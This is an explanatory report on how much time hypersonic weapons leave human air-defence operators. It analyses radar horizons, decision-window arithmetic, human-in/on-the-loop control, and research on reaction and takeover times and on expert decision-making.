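# Human operator response times in hypersonic weapon launch and defence

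## What does it mean for an operator's cycle time to approach zero?

Air and missile defence means finding hostile aircraft and missiles and shooting them down before they arrive. Computers do most of this work. A trained operator at the weapon system's console approves engagements, stops them or monitors them, and armed forces rely on that person to catch the computer's mistakes. Hypersonic weapons make this job harder because they fly and manoeuvre inside the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5), combining the speed of a ballistic missile with a much less predictable path. Russia and China have deployed them, and by the end of April 2026 US military officials had asked to send the US Army's long-delayed hypersonic missile, Dark Eagle, to the Middle East, according to Bloomberg Government's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026).

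Cycle time is the time it takes to complete one engagement or launch. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (2021), an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Cowen, Williams and Doug Cherry called for models of how the most experienced crews would react "as cycle times approach zero", whether launching hypersonic weapons or defending against them. They proposed a way to build such models but reported no measurements. The full cycle time cannot reach zero, because radars need time to detect targets and interceptors need time to fly, but the operator's part of it can.

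### The weapons

NATO defines a hypersonic weapon as one that sustains flight above Mach 5 and manoeuvres within the atmosphere while doing so. Van Wuytswinkel, a Dutch officer with long service in Patriot air defence units, and Anderson, an American F-16 pilot, describe two main designs in *An Operator's View on the Hypersonic Threat*.

A hypersonic cruise missile is powered throughout its flight, usually by a scramjet, which burns fuel in air rushing through it at supersonic speed. It can fly low, where terrain and the curve of the earth hide it from ground radars, though its engine and hot skin are bright in infrared. Russia's Tsirkon is the standard example. A hypersonic glide vehicle has no engine. A large rocket carries it to a height of typically 20 to 60 kilometres and releases it, and it glides and turns through the atmosphere before diving on its target. Russia's Avangard and China's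 DF-17 work this way. Sensors have a better chance of detecting the high launch, but once the glider is turning, defenders have more trouble predicting its target and steering interceptors towards it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

Russia's Kinzhal is a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, and it fits neither description. Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson judge its ability to manoeuvre to be very limited, but they still list it as a hypersonic system, with a reported top speed of up to Mach 10. Others also class it as hypersonic, most likely because of its speed. Speed is a poor test, because long-range ballistic missiles have flown faster than Mach 5 for decades.

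The loose use of "hypersonic" makes interception figures harder to interpret. In August 2024 Ukraine's armed forces claimed to have intercepted 30 of 117 hypersonic missiles, about a quarter. Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson warn against relying on that figure and say the reported successes against Kinzhal do not carry over to true hypersonic weapons. The available reports on Tsirkon show a much lower interception rate.

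### One missile, step by step

An engagement has six steps: detect, track, identify, decide, fire and intercept. Suppose a missile is heading for a port, and a battery of Patriot, the US Army's land-based air defence system, has orders to protect the port.

Detection and tracking are automatic. The radar picks up reflections of its own signals, and a computer joins successive reflections into a track with a position, speed and heading. The track soon gives a fair estimate of where a ballistic missile will land, but the landing point of a weapon that can turn stays uncertain for longer.

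People start to contribute at the identification stage. Automatic identification in air defence uses quite simple criteria, as SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) shows. The computer of Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that warships carry as a last line of defence, checks whether a tracked object is approaching, whether its predicted path will hit the defended point, and whether its speed lies between two preset limits. Phalanx will not engage anything outside those limits unless the crew changes them. Larger systems also send a coded query called identification friend or foe. A reply can prove that an aircraft is friendly, but silence cannot prove that a target is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will fail to reply just as a missile will.

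The operator's task is to add outside information and context to what the radar has classified, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley draws on more than 35 years of work with Patriot as an engineering psychologist.

A person or a machine must then decide whether to intercept. Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson list what a Patriot operator has to settle: whether the missile's likely target is on the list of assets to defend, whether its warhead is conventional or nuclear, whether the battery has suitable interceptors, and how many to fire at one incoming missile. Kinzhal, Tsirkon and DF-17 can carry either kind of warhead, while the Congressional Research Service (2026) knows of no American glider intended for a nuclear one. After the decision, the machine takes over again, launching and guiding the interceptor, though Patriot crews can still abort it in flight.

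Crews can choose which tasks to automate. On Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, they do this by switching on sets of rules called doctrines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares these doctrines with Patriot's modes. One doctrine automatically sends the friend-or-foe query within a chosen area. Another identifies each track as friend, unknown or hostile. A doctrine called Drop-Track determines which tracks the operator gets to judge, because it removes from the display any track that meets preset criteria for a false one, such as clutter from weather.

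### The decision window

A hypersonic flight still lasts minutes. If Mach 1 is 300 metres per second, roughly its value at high altitude, a Tsirkon would need about six minutes to cover its estimated range of 1,000 kilometres at Mach 9. A DF-17 would need ten minutes for 1,800 kilometres at Mach 10 and nearly half an hour for 2,500 kilometres at Mach 5. These times are calculated from the estimates that Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson publish, assuming constant speed and a straight path.

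The defender does not get all of those minutes. The decision window is what remains for a person after sensing, computing and interceptor flight have taken their share:

*W = T − M − F*

Here *T* is the time from first detection to the last moment at which an interception would still protect the target, *M* is the time that sensors and computers need, and *F* is the interceptor's flight time. In an invented example where *T* is 60 seconds, *M* is 15 seconds and *F* is 30 seconds, the operator has 15 seconds. If the radar detects the missile 15 seconds later, *T* falls by a quarter, to 45 seconds, and the operator has no time left.

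Letting a system fire without human approval saves the target only when the window *W* is zero or more but shorter than the time a person needs to approve the launch. If *W* is negative, automation doesn't help, because the interceptor would arrive too late even if it launched at once. The range of *W* in which automatic fire helps has to be determined empirically for a given weapon and radar, and the case for automatic fire depends heavily on how wide that range is.

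In defence, the attacker sets the deadline, so commanders could give the operator every second that faster computers save in *M*. When a force is launching its own weapons, there is often no incoming missile to set a deadline, so faster planning tools shorten the whole cycle and human approval begins to look like the slow step.

Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson put the window for everything from verifying the track to engaging it at "mere seconds". This is the judgement of experienced officers, who give no timings to support it. Older short-range systems show how quick the early steps can be. SIPRI gives a time of six seconds from detection to launch for Britain's Rapier missile system.

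The clearest case of a response window of zero is the active protection system, which is mounted on an armoured vehicle and shoots down incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles. SIPRI found 17 models, all built to run from detection to firing without a person, because the time is too short for anyone to authorize or supervise the shot. By one estimate cited by SIPRI, a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile was launched from at least 400 metres away. Anti-tank missiles are far slower than a Tsirkon, but the short distance leaves no time for an operator to act. A hypersonic missile that radar first detects late in its flight creates the same problem on a larger scale.

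Some campaigners use "decision window" differently, to mean a legal minimum time for human decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. It exempts time-critical defensive systems, where operators have the least time to decide.

### In, on and out of the loop

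Military writers describe the operator's role by its relation to a loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) sets out the three usual terms.

With a human in the loop, the system does not fire unless a person approves. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, for example, the computer identifies and ranks the threats, but the operator must authorize any launch. With a human on the loop, the system fires unless a person stops it in time. Aegis works this way under its Auto-Special doctrine, which engages any threat that meets preset parameters, though the crew can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the system fires and no person can intervene in that engagement. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into one that matches its programming. The launch crew makes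 the last human decision when it releases the drone, before anyone knows which radar it will hit.

Designers of control systems have a parallel pair of terms for what happens when the operator does nothing. Under management by consent, the system fires only if the operator acts. For example, an Aegis crew using the Auto SM doctrine gets an alert about a threatening target and must then engage it manually. Under management by exception, the system fires unless the operator halts the engagement, as Patriot's automatic mode does when a target fits its parameters.

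As the time available shrinks, the most likely outcome is that the operator doesn't respond, so the default increasingly determines what happens. Under consent, the system doesn't fire without the operator's approval, so the missile gets through and endangers the people in the port. Under exception, the interceptor launches at whatever met the parameters unless the operator stops it, even if the target is an airliner or a friendly jet. Cowen and Williams prefer consent because it keeps operators mentally engaged and counters automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and neglect evidence against it. But they make an exception for what they call "delta near-zero situations", where almost no time remains, so their general preference doesn't cover the case their question is about.

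Patriot crews faced this problem long before hypersonic weapons. Hawley regards ballistic missile engagements as too complex and too short for a person to approve each step, so crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the early 1990s. Engineers had adapted that mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for defending against a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley complains that its automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement under way.

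The distinction between a human in, on and out of the loop also becomes less clear at high speed. Scharre and Horowitz count active protection systems as on the loop because the crew can switch them off. They concede, though, that a supervisor may be too late to stop a wrong engagement and able only to prevent the next one. In that first engagement the supervisor was out of the loop, even if the system is officially classed as on the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the concept suited simpler, linear systems and is no longer useful. That goes too far for a single interception, which is still fairly linear. The terms remain useful if they are applied to one engagement and one named step, much as Scharre and Horowitz recommend when they insist on asking which function a machine performs by itself.

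The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system divides the time between human and machine in another way. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes the controls, but only after the moment when a human pilot would have pulled up, so the pilot has the whole window in which to act. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, credit it with saving 13 pilots since 2014. Missile defence can use the same sequence, but an error could do far more harm than the spoiled manoeuvre caused by a needless pull-up, because an interceptor fired needlessly can kill a crew.

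Whether a defence should be built that way depends on how much time there is between detecting a hypersonic weapon and the last useful launch, what trained people do in that time, and how often they are right. Those answers help determine which decisions a weapon system should make by itself. There is little direct evidence on operators facing manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, and most measurements come from slower aircraft, ballistic missiles and laboratory tasks.

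## How much time does a hypersonic weapon leave the defender?

The decision window depends heavily on how far away the missile is when the defender starts tracking it. The curve of the earth limits that distance for a radar on the ground or on a ship.

### The radar horizon

Radar engineers estimate the distance at which a missile comes over the horizon with a short formula:

*d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)*

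Here *d* is the distance in kilometres, and *h₁* and *h₂* are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. From a height *h* above a sphere of radius *R*, the horizon is about √(2*Rh*) away. Air bends radar beams slightly downwards, so they reach a little past the geometric horizon. Engineers allow for this by using a radius of about 8,500 kilometres, a third larger than the earth's real radius, which gives the 4.12. The beam can reach the missile once the distance between the radar and the missile has shrunk to the sum of their horizon distances.

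If a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water, a missile skimming the sea at 10 metres appears at about 31 kilometres. At 1 kilometre per second, it hits the ship 31 seconds later. That speed is about Mach 3 at sea level, which is supersonic but not hypersonic. At Mach 5 the ship would have about 18 seconds, although drag and heating make that speed very hard to sustain in such dense air. Raising the radar to 40 metres adds less than 8 kilometres. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres would have a line of sight to the same missile from about 400 kilometres.

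Gliders fly much higher, so they clear the horizon much earlier. At an altitude of 30 kilometres, a glider comes into the ship's line of sight at about 730 kilometres, which is six minutes away at 2 kilometres per second. The radar also has to be powerful enough to detect it. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar that can just track a glider at 150 kilometres would need more than 500 times the power to track it at 730 kilometres, all else being equal. Six minutes is therefore an upper limit, and a battery may get far less.

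Ground radars can detect a hypersonic glider from at most "a few hundred kilometers" away, according to *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021). The glider's low path makes this distance much shorter than for a long-range ballistic missile, which usually climbs above 1,000 kilometres, where a sufficiently powerful radar could detect it from more than 3,000 kilometres away. Tracy and Wright add that the hot plasma around a glider might change its radar echo.

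### From distance to seconds

With distances and speeds put in, the formula for the window, *W = T − M − F*, becomes:

*W = (R − r)/v − r/u − M*

*R* is the distance at which the defender has a usable track, and *r* is the distance at which the interceptor must meet the missile. The missile flies at speed *v* and the interceptor at an average speed *u*. *M* is still the time that sensors and computers need. The formula assumes that the radar, the launcher and the defended port are in one place and that the missile flies straight at them without slowing down.

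All the numbers in the following example are invented. A battery starts tracking at 150 kilometres and must intercept at 20. Its interceptor averages 1 kilometre per second and its machines need 15 seconds. A missile at 2 kilometres per second takes 65 seconds to fly from 150 kilometres to 20. The interceptor needs 20 of those seconds and the machines need 15, so the operator has 30. Changing the speed or the tracking distance changes the result quickly:

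| Tracking starts at | Missile speed | Time until the missile is at 20 km | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 km | 2 km/s | 65 s | 30 s |
| 150 km | 2.7 km/s | 48 s | 13 s |
| 150 km | 3 km/s | 43 s | 8 s |
| 150 km | 3.7 km/s | 35 s | 0 s |
| 100 km | 2 km/s | 40 s | 5 s |
| 100 km | 3 km/s | 27 s | −8 s |

The row for 2.7 kilometres per second corresponds to Mach 9 at high altitude, roughly the speed reported for Tsirkon.

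Starting to track the slowest missile in the table 50 kilometres further out gives the defender 25 more seconds. Cutting the machine time from 15 seconds to 5 adds 10 seconds, and so does doubling the interceptor's speed. Moving the intercept from 20 to 30 kilometres out keeps debris and a possible nuclear warhead further from the port, but it leaves the defender 15 seconds less, because the missile reaches that point sooner and the interceptor takes longer to get there.

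By the same arithmetic, the range of cases in which automatic fire changes the outcome can be narrow. If approval takes 10 seconds and the missile travels at 2 kilometres per second, automatic fire changes the outcome only when tracking starts between 90 and 110 kilometres away. Above 110 kilometres the operator has time to approve, and below 90 the interceptor launches too late even with automatic fire. If tracking starts at 150 kilometres, automatic fire changes the outcome only for missile speeds between about 2.9 and 3.7 kilometres per second. These ranges could be wider or narrower for a real radar and interceptor.

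The invented example has so far assumed a straight path, but a missile may turn. The radar might track one from 150 kilometres while it appears to be heading for a town further down the coast. If it turns towards the port at 90 kilometres, it will reach the intercept point in 35 seconds, and the interceptor needs 20 of those. If the computers have to repeat all 15 seconds of their work, the operator has no time left. If they need only 5 seconds to update the track, the operator has 10. Although the crew has been watching the missile since 150 kilometres, it only has to decide whether to defend the port once the missile turns.

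### Several missiles at once

Attackers can usually send several missiles at once. If four arrive together and one operator has to approve each engagement separately, the 30-second window leaves 7.5 seconds per missile. If the missiles travel at 3 kilometres per second, the operator has about 2 seconds for each.

The spacing of the missiles matters as well as their number. If each missile leaves a 30-second window, an operator who needs 10 seconds per missile can deal with three that arrive together. If they come 5 seconds apart, the operator falls 5 seconds further behind with each one and misses the deadline for the sixth. If they come 10 seconds apart, the operator can keep up for as long as the interceptors last. This assumes that the operator takes them in order and never tires, and that the computers can handle every track in parallel.

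Mixed salvos also disrupt the order in which the operator must deal with threats. A slow drone may have been on the display for minutes when a fast missile appears behind it, and the missile can have the earlier deadline. The operator then needs time to notice the missile and stop the current task.

Missile defenders prefer to fire one interceptor, check the result and fire again only if it missed. The invented battery doesn't have time to do this. A second interceptor would have to launch when the missile was 60 kilometres away, so the first would have to reach the missile at least that far out. At 1 kilometre per second, the first interceptor would take a minute to get there, while the missile covered 120 kilometres. It would therefore have to launch when the missile was at least 180 kilometres away, before the battery had started tracking it. The crew must instead decide at the outset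 how many interceptors to fire, without knowing whether one would be enough. Ukraine and the Gulf have made that decision harder. Military Times reported in September 2026 that Patriot interceptors are in constant short supply and that operators must decide quickly where to use them.

An operator can save time by approving a group of engagements with one action. Approving ten engagements this way takes about as long as approving one, but the operator examines each track less closely and is more likely to miss a friendly aircraft among them.

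Officials treat salvos as an unsolved problem for the whole defence, not only for the operator. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2026 that salvo size and complexity were "a very tough problem" (*To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the US Congressional Budget Office has since estimated the cost of Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, at up to $1.2 trillion, and that the shield would still probably fail to stop an all-out attack. A shortage of interceptors could cause that failure however fast the operators were, even if automatic approval cleared the queue at the console.

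### Do hypersonic weapons really shorten the time?

The claim that hypersonic weapons leave too little time for a human response is older than their use in war. In 2017 Paul Bradbeer, a sales manager at the British electronic-warfare company MASS, predicted that hypersonic missiles would arrive too fast, and with too few warning signs, for responses with a person in the loop to cope. His remedy, reported in *Navies must focus on auto EW systems to survive hypersonic missiles* (Chuter, 2017), was to automate ships' electronic warfare. White (2026) argued in *The imperative for hypersonic strike weapons and counterhypersonic defenses* that these weapons strain every step of the defence from detection to engagement. White ran the Pentagon's hypersonics work from 2018 to 2023 and knows the subject well, but his consultancy's clients include Lockheed Martin and GE Aerospace, which make hypersonic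 systems, and GE Aerospace helped to pay for the report.

Tracy and Wright used simulations to test the claim about speed. They modelled a glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle, and compared it with a ballistic warhead of the same weight launched on the same rocket. Drag slows a glider throughout its glide, so one that starts gliding at 6 kilometres per second loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres. A ballistic warhead avoids most of this drag because it spends most of its flight above the atmosphere. The warhead reached intercontinental targets before the glider on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than usual, and somewhat after the glider on the usual high arc. The Congressional Research Service also wrote in May 2026 that a glider would not travel faster than a ballistic warhead, though either would arrive in minutes, while an aircraft or subsonic cruise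 missile would take hours.

Tracy and Wright conclude from this that hypersonic weapons are unlikely to reduce the time to respond meaningfully. The argument is strong for warning of attacks between continents. Satellites detect the launch of the rocket whether it carries a glider or a warhead. In their model, the glide begins about 10 minutes after launch, and the glider needs at least 13 more minutes to cover a further 5,000 kilometres, even if it never slows down. National leaders deciding on nuclear retaliation would have much the same warning as they have had for decades.

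The main limit of this result, which Tracy and Wright acknowledge, is that better gliders would change their calculations considerably. Breaking Defense (2021) asked whether the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, is a good model for newer designs. The simulation also leaves out cruise missiles such as Tsirkon, whose engines keep them from slowing down as a glider does. An attacker can also shorten the warning time by choosing a different route. According to the Congressional Research Service, China has reportedly tested a glider on a rocket that put it into orbit first. Such a weapon could approach the United States over the South Pole, away from the early-warning sensors that cover the north.

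Total flight time matters less for a battery at the end of the flight path. Its window starts when it has a usable track, and a slower missile can leave it less time. With the invented battery's interceptor and computers, a ballistic warhead arriving at 3 kilometres per second and tracked from 400 kilometres leaves the operator about 92 seconds. A glider arriving at 2 kilometres per second and tracked from 100 kilometres leaves 5 seconds. Gliders can therefore be slower, as Tracy and Wright say, and still give defenders less time. Defenders lose that time because they detect the glider late and are unsure where it is heading, which rhetoric about unmatched speed obscures.

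Manoeuvring also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because it slows the glider. To turn, a glider rolls and uses part of its lift to push itself sideways. That leaves less lift to hold it up, so it sinks into denser air and loses speed faster. In a later paper, Wright and Tracy find that gliders appear to need to maintain their speed throughout the glide to evade current defences. A glider that weaves to hide its destination therefore loses some of the speed that protects it and gives the defender slightly more time.

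The positive windows in the table run from 5 to 30 seconds. This fits the "mere seconds" described by Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson, but the table's inputs are invented and can't confirm it. Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson attribute the short time partly to line-of-sight limits that delay detection, which is consistent with the horizon formula. Their stronger conclusion, that hypersonic weapons compress decisions "beyond human limits", depends on how quickly trained people decide as well as on the missile.

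### Tracking from space

A satellite is above the missile, so the horizon limits it much less than it limits a ground radar. American early-warning satellites have used infrared sensors to detect the heat of rocket launches since the 1970s. A glider's surface is also hot, at well above 1,000 degrees Celsius for much of its flight. Tracy and Wright compared a glider's calculated brightness with estimates of what the sensors can detect. The older satellites could follow a glider with an initial speed of 6 kilometres per second for its first 19 minutes, or about three quarters of its maximum range. A newer type, first launched in 2011, could probably follow it for nearly the whole glide.

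The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025) quotes Mike Griffin, a former Pentagon research chief, as saying that hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than what the United States normally tracks from geostationary orbit. This seems to contradict the simulation, but both can be true, because a glider can be much dimmer than a rocket plume and still bright enough to detect. A glider dims as it slows, and in the simulation the older satellites lose sight of it at 3.5 kilometres per second and the newer ones at 1.6. China's DF-17, at a reported Mach 5 to 10, would glide at roughly 1.5 to 3 kilometres per second. If it glows like the modelled vehicle, the older satellites would lose it once its rocket burned out, while the newer ones could follow it until near the end of its flight. This inference relies on a model of a larger class of weapon, but it suggests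 that the reassuring result for intercontinental gliders doesn't fully apply to the regional ones that a Patriot crew is more likely to face.

After fading from the newer satellites' view, the modelled glider could fly another 400 kilometres forward or 200 to the side, threatening an area about the size of Pennsylvania. A country can act on a warning that broad, but a battery commander needs to know whether a particular port is the target.

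The United States is building new satellites to close this gap. The low-orbit satellites of the Space Development Agency's tracking layer have a wide field of view and are meant to find the missile. They then direct a more sensitive sensor with a narrower view, the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor, which is meant to track the missile precisely enough to guide an interceptor. A transport layer of about 300 to more than 500 satellites is to carry the data to weapons on the ground.

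If such a track reached the invented battery when the missile was 500 kilometres away, the window at 2 kilometres per second would grow from 30 seconds to 205. A rougher track would not be good enough to fire on, but it would give the crew 175 seconds before their own radar picked the missile up at 150 kilometres. They could use that time to identify the missile, check for friendly aircraft and decide provisionally whether to engage. If the missile turned late, they would have to reconsider, but they would have less to work out from scratch.

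Moving and processing the data takes up some of the time gained. In September 2026 Military Times described a Pentagon request for AI software that would combine data on space and missile threats and display it within five seconds of its arrival, preferably within two. These are requirements for software still to be built, not measurements of present systems. Five seconds is a small part of a 205-second window, but it is the entire window if tracking starts at 100 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service also reports that some analysts think the American command system could not process the data quickly enough to stop a hypersonic weapon, so better sensors alone may not give operators the extra time.

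Commanders may also prefer to use the time to intercept the missile earlier. The Glide Phase Interceptor, which Northrop Grumman is developing with Japan as a partner, is meant to hit gliders before they begin their final dive. Suppose it had to hit a glider 200 kilometres away and averaged 2 kilometres per second. With the same missile speed and machine time as before, the operator would have no time to respond unless tracking began more than 430 kilometres out. Tracking from 600 kilometres would leave 85 seconds. An early interception can leave time for a second attempt, but it uses much of the time the satellites provide.

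Progress is hard to judge from public sources. In a test in March 2025, the Missile Defense Agency and the US Navy used data from the new sensor to detect and track a manoeuvring hypersonic target. The engagement was simulated, so the test showed that the data could support a shot, but not that an interceptor would hit. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Ability to Defend Against a Hypersonic Missile Attack* (2026) might resolve much of this uncertainty, but it is classified in full.

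Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2026 that the American homeland had no defense against hypersonic weapons. US forces abroad do have Patriot batteries and Aegis ships. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, aims to have an operational capability by the summer of 2028. His $183 billion estimate includes about $10 billion to speed up work in space.

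The Glide Phase Interceptor may take longer. Congress ordered a first capability by the end of 2029, but the Congressional Research Service cites reports of a delay to 2035. If the satellites arrive on time and the interceptor does not, crews will spend several years able to track a weapon earlier but still intercepting it close to its target. During those years, operators could have most of the added seconds to respond.

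## How quickly and how well can a trained person decide?

Most people can press a button within a quarter of a second of seeing a light. The operator of the invented battery had 5 to 30 seconds, when there was any time at all, so the time taken to press the button hardly matters. Operators spend the time noticing that a decision is due, working out what the track is and judging whether to fire at it. The best measurements of these steps come from other tasks, such as searching luggage, matching faces, driving and defending simulated ships.

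### From reflex to judgement

Woods and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Influencing the Latency of Simple Reaction Time*, asked 1,469 people to press a button as soon as they saw a signal. Participants took 231 milliseconds on average, including a small delay in the equipment.

Choosing between several responses takes longer. The psychologist William Hick (1952), in *On the Rate of Gain of Information*, timed how quickly a person could press the right key when one of up to ten lamps lit up. The result became known as Hick's law:

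*T = a + b log₂(n + 1)*

*T* is the reaction time and *n* is the number of equally likely options. The constant *a* is the time taken by steps that don't depend on the choice, such as moving the finger, and *b* is the time added whenever *n* + 1 doubles. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that no lamp lights up. If *b* is 0.15 seconds, a typical value, and *a* is 0.08 seconds, a person takes 0.23 seconds with one option, 0.32 with two and 0.56 with eight.

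By this formula, an operator choosing between "engage", "hold" and "abort" would need about 0.4 seconds to pick the button. But a radar track rarely indicates the right response as clearly as Hick's lamps indicated the right key.

People can take longer to rule something out than to find it. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices search X-ray images of bags for a gun or a knife. Correct answers took 2.8 seconds on average when there was a weapon and 5.3 seconds when there wasn't, because people can stop once they find a weapon but otherwise have to keep looking. The participants had to uncover each image piece by piece with a mouse, which probably slowed them down, so the difference matters more than the exact times. Radar operators may likewise need longer for an aircraft that doesn't answer the friend-or-foe query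 than for one that does.

*Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) used a task much closer to air defence, a simulation of the work of tactical coordinators on Canadian frigates. Up to ten aircraft moved across a radar display at once, and the 51 participants, all students, classified each one using five pieces of information, including its altitude and whether it had identified itself as friendly. They also judged how soon hostile aircraft would reach the ship, and fired missiles at those aircraft. Meanwhile, some aircraft that had seemed harmless or doubtful turned hostile, visibly changing speed or direction as they did.

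Students using the basic display failed to act on 13% of these changes within 15 seconds. Eye-tracking showed that they had looked at about 89% of the aircraft that turned hostile but still missed some of those changes. When they looked at a change and missed it, their eyes rested on the aircraft for a total of 0.7 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for the changes they caught.

The crew faces the same kind of change when a glider turns towards a new target. Fifteen seconds is longer than most of the windows calculated for the invented battery, so an operator busy with other tracks might not notice the turn until the window had closed. An alarm would probably help, but it would have to stand out from the other alarms in a large attack.

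### Taking over after watching

An operator on the loop has to switch from watching to acting. The best measurements of how long this switch takes come from research on drivers of automated cars.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The studies' average takeover times ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.7 seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they had been using a handheld device.

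People take longer when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 drivers in a simulator take back control when the car prompted them, with no hazard ahead. The median time was 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for those reading a newspaper. The slowest response took more than 20 seconds in both conditions. These drivers had no reason to hurry, so their times are a poor estimate for a crew under attack. But the spread in their times shows that an average can be misleading when the system has to work with whoever is at the console.

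Takeover time is also a poor measure of understanding. Timing usually stops when the driver touches the wheel or a pedal, but the driver may still be assessing the traffic. An operator needs some reason to think the machine is wrong before vetoing an engagement. If the system fired after 3 seconds, an operator who needed 2.7 seconds just to reach the controls would have almost no time to find such a reason.

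Trained crews expecting an attack are probably quicker than drivers reading newspapers. They compare less well after hours on watch with nothing requiring their attention.

### Why haste costs accuracy

Psychologists often explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with models of evidence accumulation. Suppose an operator has to decide whether a track is a missile or an airliner. In these models, each moment of looking gives an unreliable hint, and the brain adds the hints together. If there is no deadline, the operator answers when the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes answers slower but more accurate. A deadline forces the operator to answer with whatever evidence has built up by then.

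In the simplest version, with two equally likely answers and a fixed deadline, the chance of being right is:

*P = Φ(k√t)*

Here *t* is the time spent gathering evidence and *k* is the strength of the evidence relative to its random error. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. The square root appears because the evidence grows in proportion to time, while the random errors partly cancel and grow only with the square root of time.

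If *k* is 0.5, an invented value, the operator is right 98% of the time after 16 seconds, 84% after 4 seconds and 69% after 1 second. Cutting the time from 16 seconds to 8 lowers accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and cutting it from 4 to 2 lowers it by 8. As the time approaches zero, accuracy approaches 50%, the same as guessing.

The luggage experiment shows a loss of about this size. Rieger and colleagues gave some participants 10 seconds per bag and others 5. Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5. People in the 5-second group searched faster, but they also gave up sooner when they hadn't found a weapon. Their sensitivity, a measure of how well they could tell dangerous bags from safe ones, was 1.96, compared with 2.81 in the 10-second group. The formula predicts that halving the time would reduce 2.81 to 1.99. The close match is partly luck, because people in the 10-second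 group used less than half their time on average.

The shorter time limit mainly made people miss more weapons. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points for bags with a weapon and by 4 points for bags without one. Rieger and colleagues had told participants that failing to answer in time would count as "no weapon", which may explain some of the extra misses. Under management by consent, failing to answer also counts as a "no".

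More time doesn't always help this much. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 online participants pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. Participants answered before and after seeing a computer's opinion. Averaged over both answers, accuracy was 70.2% with 2 seconds of viewing and 73.7% with 10. The gain was probably small because most people had taken in what they could use from the photographs within 2 seconds.

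A radar keeps producing new measurements, so a track, unlike a photograph, can become clearer with time. But some evidence stays misleading however often it is collected. If a friendly aircraft has a broken transponder, it won't reply to repeated requests to identify itself, and the operator may only become more confident in the wrong answer. An operator with extra seconds would do better to seek another kind of information, for example by asking air traffic control whether an airliner is due.

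### What experience changes

Training mainly helps people recognise what they are looking at and recall how to respond. It does little to shorten the quarter-second reflex.

*Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) describes research on fire commanders by Klein and his colleagues in the 1980s. They examined 156 decision points from more than 30 difficult incidents. Commanders made over 80% of the decisions in less than a minute. The commanders said they hadn't compared any options, although the researchers had expected them to compare a few under such pressure.

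Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model. An experienced commander sees that a fire resembles a familiar type, remembers the usual response, and imagines carrying it out in this building. If it seems likely to work, the commander gives the order. Otherwise, the commander adjusts the plan or considers the next most typical response. When the situation is unclear, the commander first tries to build a story that accounts for all the signs.

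Naval officers appear to decide in much the same way. In *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) studied 183 decisions from 14 incidents, drawing on 31 Aegis personnel. The officers arrived at 95% of their options for action by recognition. In *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*, Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996) studied commanding officers and tactical action officers, who direct a ship's weapons, in real air-defence incidents. According to Klein, these officers compared options less than 5% of the time.

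By then, the US Navy had started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme, after one of its cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports how officers worked out what was happening around their ship. In 87% of the relevant exchanges of information, they matched what they saw to something they had seen before, and in 12% they built a new story to explain the evidence.

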